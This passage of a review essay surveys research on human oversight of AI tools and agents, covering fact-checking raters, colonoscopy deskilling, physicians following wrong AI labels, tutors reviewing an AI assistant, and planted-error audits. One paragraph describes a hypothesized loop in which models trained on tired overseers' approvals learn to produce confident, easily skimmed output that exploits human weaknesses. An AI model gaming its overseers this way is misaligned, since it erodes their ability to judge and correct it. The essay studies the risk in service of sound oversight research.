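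People can also direct the work as it develops. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, randomly assigned 800 people to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation with one of four tools. One tool gave them a complete AI analysis in a standard framework. Another started with the same framework empty, and the AI filled it in as people decided what to examine. These two groups covered about the same number of important points, and both covered more than people using an ordinary chatbot. People who directed the analysis asked for a wider range of analyses and found the work less effortful than those who were given the complete one.

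Involving people earlier does not always add to their effort. But it did not make them much more critical, since requests to check or challenge the AI's analysis remained uncommon. The framework also did not improve how well people covered the risks of a proposed deal. The researchers cite earlier work showing that people who use a checklist can overlook whatever it leaves out. The same may be true of decision cards and workflow graphs.

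Reviewing an agent's work afterwards lets the agent work without interruption and lets the evaluator see what each choice led to. People also seem to mostly work this way already. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers did little real-time monitoring of coding agents and relied more on checking the finished work. But a finished result is harder to reject, even when it can still be changed. An analyst who has already written the report may be as reluctant to change a weighting method as Penda's clinicians were to change a treatment they had already explained.

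By default, an agent should ask before doing anything that is hard or impossible to undo, such as making a purchase, deleting a file or messaging a customer. It can make the remaining choices itself and list those that affected the result, with alternatives where they take little compute to produce. On a long task, it could also stop at a few points where a wrong choice would waste hours of later work. These measures work only if evaluators still know enough to recognise a bad choice, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that extended use of AI erodes that ability.

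## What happens to support over months of use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted an hour or two, but a rater or a doctor may use the same tool for years. In that time they may get better at the work, or lose skills they no longer practise.

### When evaluators improve

Quotations no longer clearly helped raters in the third round of fact-checking by Jain and colleagues. Unaided raters judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. The third round also tested two of the fuller displays. The table shows overall accuracy when people judged the 280 low-confidence sentences and the AI judged the rest.

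| What raters saw | Accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| No help | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Routing to unaided raters raised accuracy 2.6 points above the AI's own, compared with 1.6 points in the first round. The fullest display erased more than half of the 2.6-point gain. On the 280 sentences, it lowered individual raters' accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

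In the second round, raters with that display had done slightly better overall than unaided raters, though chance could explain the difference. The change probably occurred because the raters had improved and the assistant had not. Its verdicts on these sentences were right 60.5% of the time. By accepting all of them, a rater who scored 67.3% alone, as in the second round, would lose about 7 points, while one who scored 74.1% would lose about 14. The quotations may have stopped helping because practised raters could find similar evidence themselves.

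Practice may not explain all of the improvement. Jain and colleagues compared the pool's averages, so some of the rise could come from weaker raters leaving. Raters also worked more slowly, completing about 13 sentences an hour across the four groups, compared with 25 for the unaided raters in the first round. Having an assistant slows people down, but the raters may also have become more careful. Some had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks.

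A developer who had tested the assistant only in the second round would have adopted the quotations, but by the third round the quotations were slowing ratings with no clear benefit. The result could change again if the assistant improved or the developer hired new raters, so one test can't settle which display to use. A developer could keep a small random share of the work unaided and repeat the comparison every few months.

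### Loss of skill

The raters kept practising because they still had to judge every sentence. Automation that takes over the work itself removes this practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and awareness of what is happening. They need both most when the system fails and they have to take over.

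The best-known evidence that AI has this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that helps doctors detect growths. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study of these centres by Budzyń and colleagues. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all performed without the tool. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

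The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The patients differed too, but the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which makes the fall harder to explain. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change, so it is unclear whether patients came to harm.

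A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
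| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool. Their rate afterwards, 36.3%, was still higher than before they had it, but almost all of that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for a change in the mix of patients.

The trial could still have missed a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points. These doctors found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, and that practice could have hidden a loss.

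Another difference between the studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after doctors stop using AI. That would not reassure a hospital that plans to keep using AI. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though doctors' growing experience could again have hidden a loss. Sánchez searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study.

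### The argument about agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People normally stay good at a task by looking for evidence, weighing alternatives and doubting what they find. An agent does much of this for them and leaves them to approve its steps. After many approvals, they stop reading the steps closely. People new to a task may never learn enough to recognise a mistake.

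The paper also describes how this could affect later models. Suppose a developer trains the next model on these approvals, treating each one as a sign of good work. Tired overseers approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the next model produces more of them. Its overseers then have even less reason to look closely, and their approvals become even less reliable as a measure of quality. Training could plausibly exploit human weaknesses this way, but the paper presents this as a possibility and does not test it.

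Some of their evidence is indirect, such as a study that found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. The researchers measured brain activity during the writing, so the result suggests that people were less engaged, not that they had lost the ability to write.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts, and its user has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The fact-checking raters' improvement gives the objection some support, but those raters judged sentences themselves, which gave them much more practice than people get from only approving an agent's steps.

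### When outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which 223 physicians still followed an AI's wrong classifications even though they could see the consequences, which might have helped them notice its mistakes. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had no such feedback.

Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as less sensitive, but the classification made no difference to recovery. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the treatment was for each group, from 0 to 100.

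| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

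In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions made the classification look right. At these rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones, because fewer "less sensitive" patients received an effective treatment. To discover the error, a physician had to exclude untreated patients and compare recovery rates among the treated ones, which were about 70% in both groups.

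In the second experiment, the treatment had no effect, but most treated patients recovered anyway. Physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones to see that the treatment wasn't working. Because they treated most of the "highly sensitive" group, they typically had only six or seven untreated patients in it for comparison.

The physicians were recruited through an online platform and reported their own profession. They knew nothing about the disease or how well the AI had been tested. Trusting its classifications was reasonable at first but became harder to justify as the outcomes accumulated. The experiments had no comparison group without the AI's labels. In an earlier version, members of the public made the same mistake with labels that the researchers had not attributed to an AI, so the problem may lie with labels in general.

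### Oversight as a job

Even a capable evaluator may stop trying if the work seems pointless. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study with eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for a university statistics course. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor read at least five of the assistant's conversations with students every week and commented on how it should have behaved.

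The tutors could manage the workload, but they found the task repetitive and felt cut off from the students. They also couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect. The lecturer wanted to check the comments' quality before letting them change what students saw, so the researchers used the comments only once, to revise the assistant's instructions in week nine.

At the same time, the researchers added five features to the tutors' interface. Tutors most valued a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a page for discussing them with other tutors. They liked receiving comments on their own reviews but wanted them more often. Being able to message students created little sense of connection because the students were anonymous and couldn't reply. Tutors had little use for the fifth feature, which saved conversations for later, though one tutor used it to collect cases to discuss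 with colleagues.

The new features left two problems unsolved. Tutors still doubted that their comments mattered, because the assistant did not keep changing in response. They also had no agreed standard for good behaviour. One tutor noticed that they had treated opposite behaviours as problems in different conversations. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements, but someone responsible for the assistant has to decide how it should behave.

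Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers. The researchers say this could make the work more rewarding, but warn that it could also make the tutors' judgement less independent of the system they were checking.

Only eight tutors took part, and they used the new features for about three weeks, so the study is better at identifying problems than at measuring improvements. In discussions, tutors praised the sense of community, yet in the questionnaires all but one rated the work as no more connected to other people than before, or less so. The researchers did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

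### The cost of disagreeing

Evaluators who care about the work may still have reasons to go along with the AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports an experiment in which mock juries considered malpractice claims against radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. They sided with the patient less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

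This could make doctors reluctant to reject false alarms. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, of which ten show a real bleed. Dismissing the 90 false alarms spares those patients unnecessary tests, but if the radiologist also dismisses one real bleed, a jury will hear about that case. Ordering more tests for all 100 patients is safer for the radiologist, even if it is worse for most of the patients. When the AI finds no bleed, the radiologist is instead tempted to order no further tests, because agreeing with the AI offers some legal protection.

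In the simulated trials, jurors were less likely to rule against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. Bettelheim also reports that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the legal risk, if doctors have time. Few real cases have tested the question. But employers can create similar pressure without a lawsuit, as Penda did when it compared clinicians by their number of unresolved alerts.

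### Countermeasures and their evidence

Mitchell and colleagues propose several protections for organisations that use agents. Overseers would regularly do the underlying task without AI, take breaks and rotate between jobs. Nobody would oversee work they benefit from approving, and managers would drop output targets that discourage careful checking. The organisation would also audit past decisions and monitor how people review. Two new monitoring ideas are to check whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's output becomes easier to skim as overseers tire. The paper does not test these measures.

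Planting known errors in an agent's work is the most direct way to check whether overseers are paying attention, but a handful of errors gives a very noisy result. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of errors will catch six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight by chance. With 50 planted errors, the same reviewer will catch 30 or fewer less than one time in 500. The test should also include work known to be sound, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

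Experiments on code review have used planted errors to measure how many flaws people find. These experiments support using planted errors as a test, but they don't show that the errors keep reviewers alert for months. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the scores to rank staff, reviewers may learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

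Feedback on results has been tested more directly. The physicians saw the outcome after every patient, but this did not correct their view of the AI. A tool could instead add up the outcomes and compare recovery rates for treated and untreated patients under each label. Physicians would then not have to remember 60 cases and work out the right comparison themselves, but Vinas and colleagues did not test such a tool. The comparison would also require some patients under each label to go untreated, which may be unethical if doctors believe the treatment works.

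The evidence for regular unaided work is weaker than its popularity suggests. After the AI tool arrived, the Polish doctors still performed just under half of their colonoscopies without it, but their unaided detection rate fell. If the tool caused the fall, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian trial tested giving up AI altogether, so it doesn't show whether occasional unaided practice protects skill while people keep using AI.

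Unaided work is more certainly useful for measuring the effect of support. In the third round of fact-checking, raters with the fullest display were still more accurate than the AI on the low-confidence sentences. But the display was doing harm, which the researchers could tell only because another group had worked without it.
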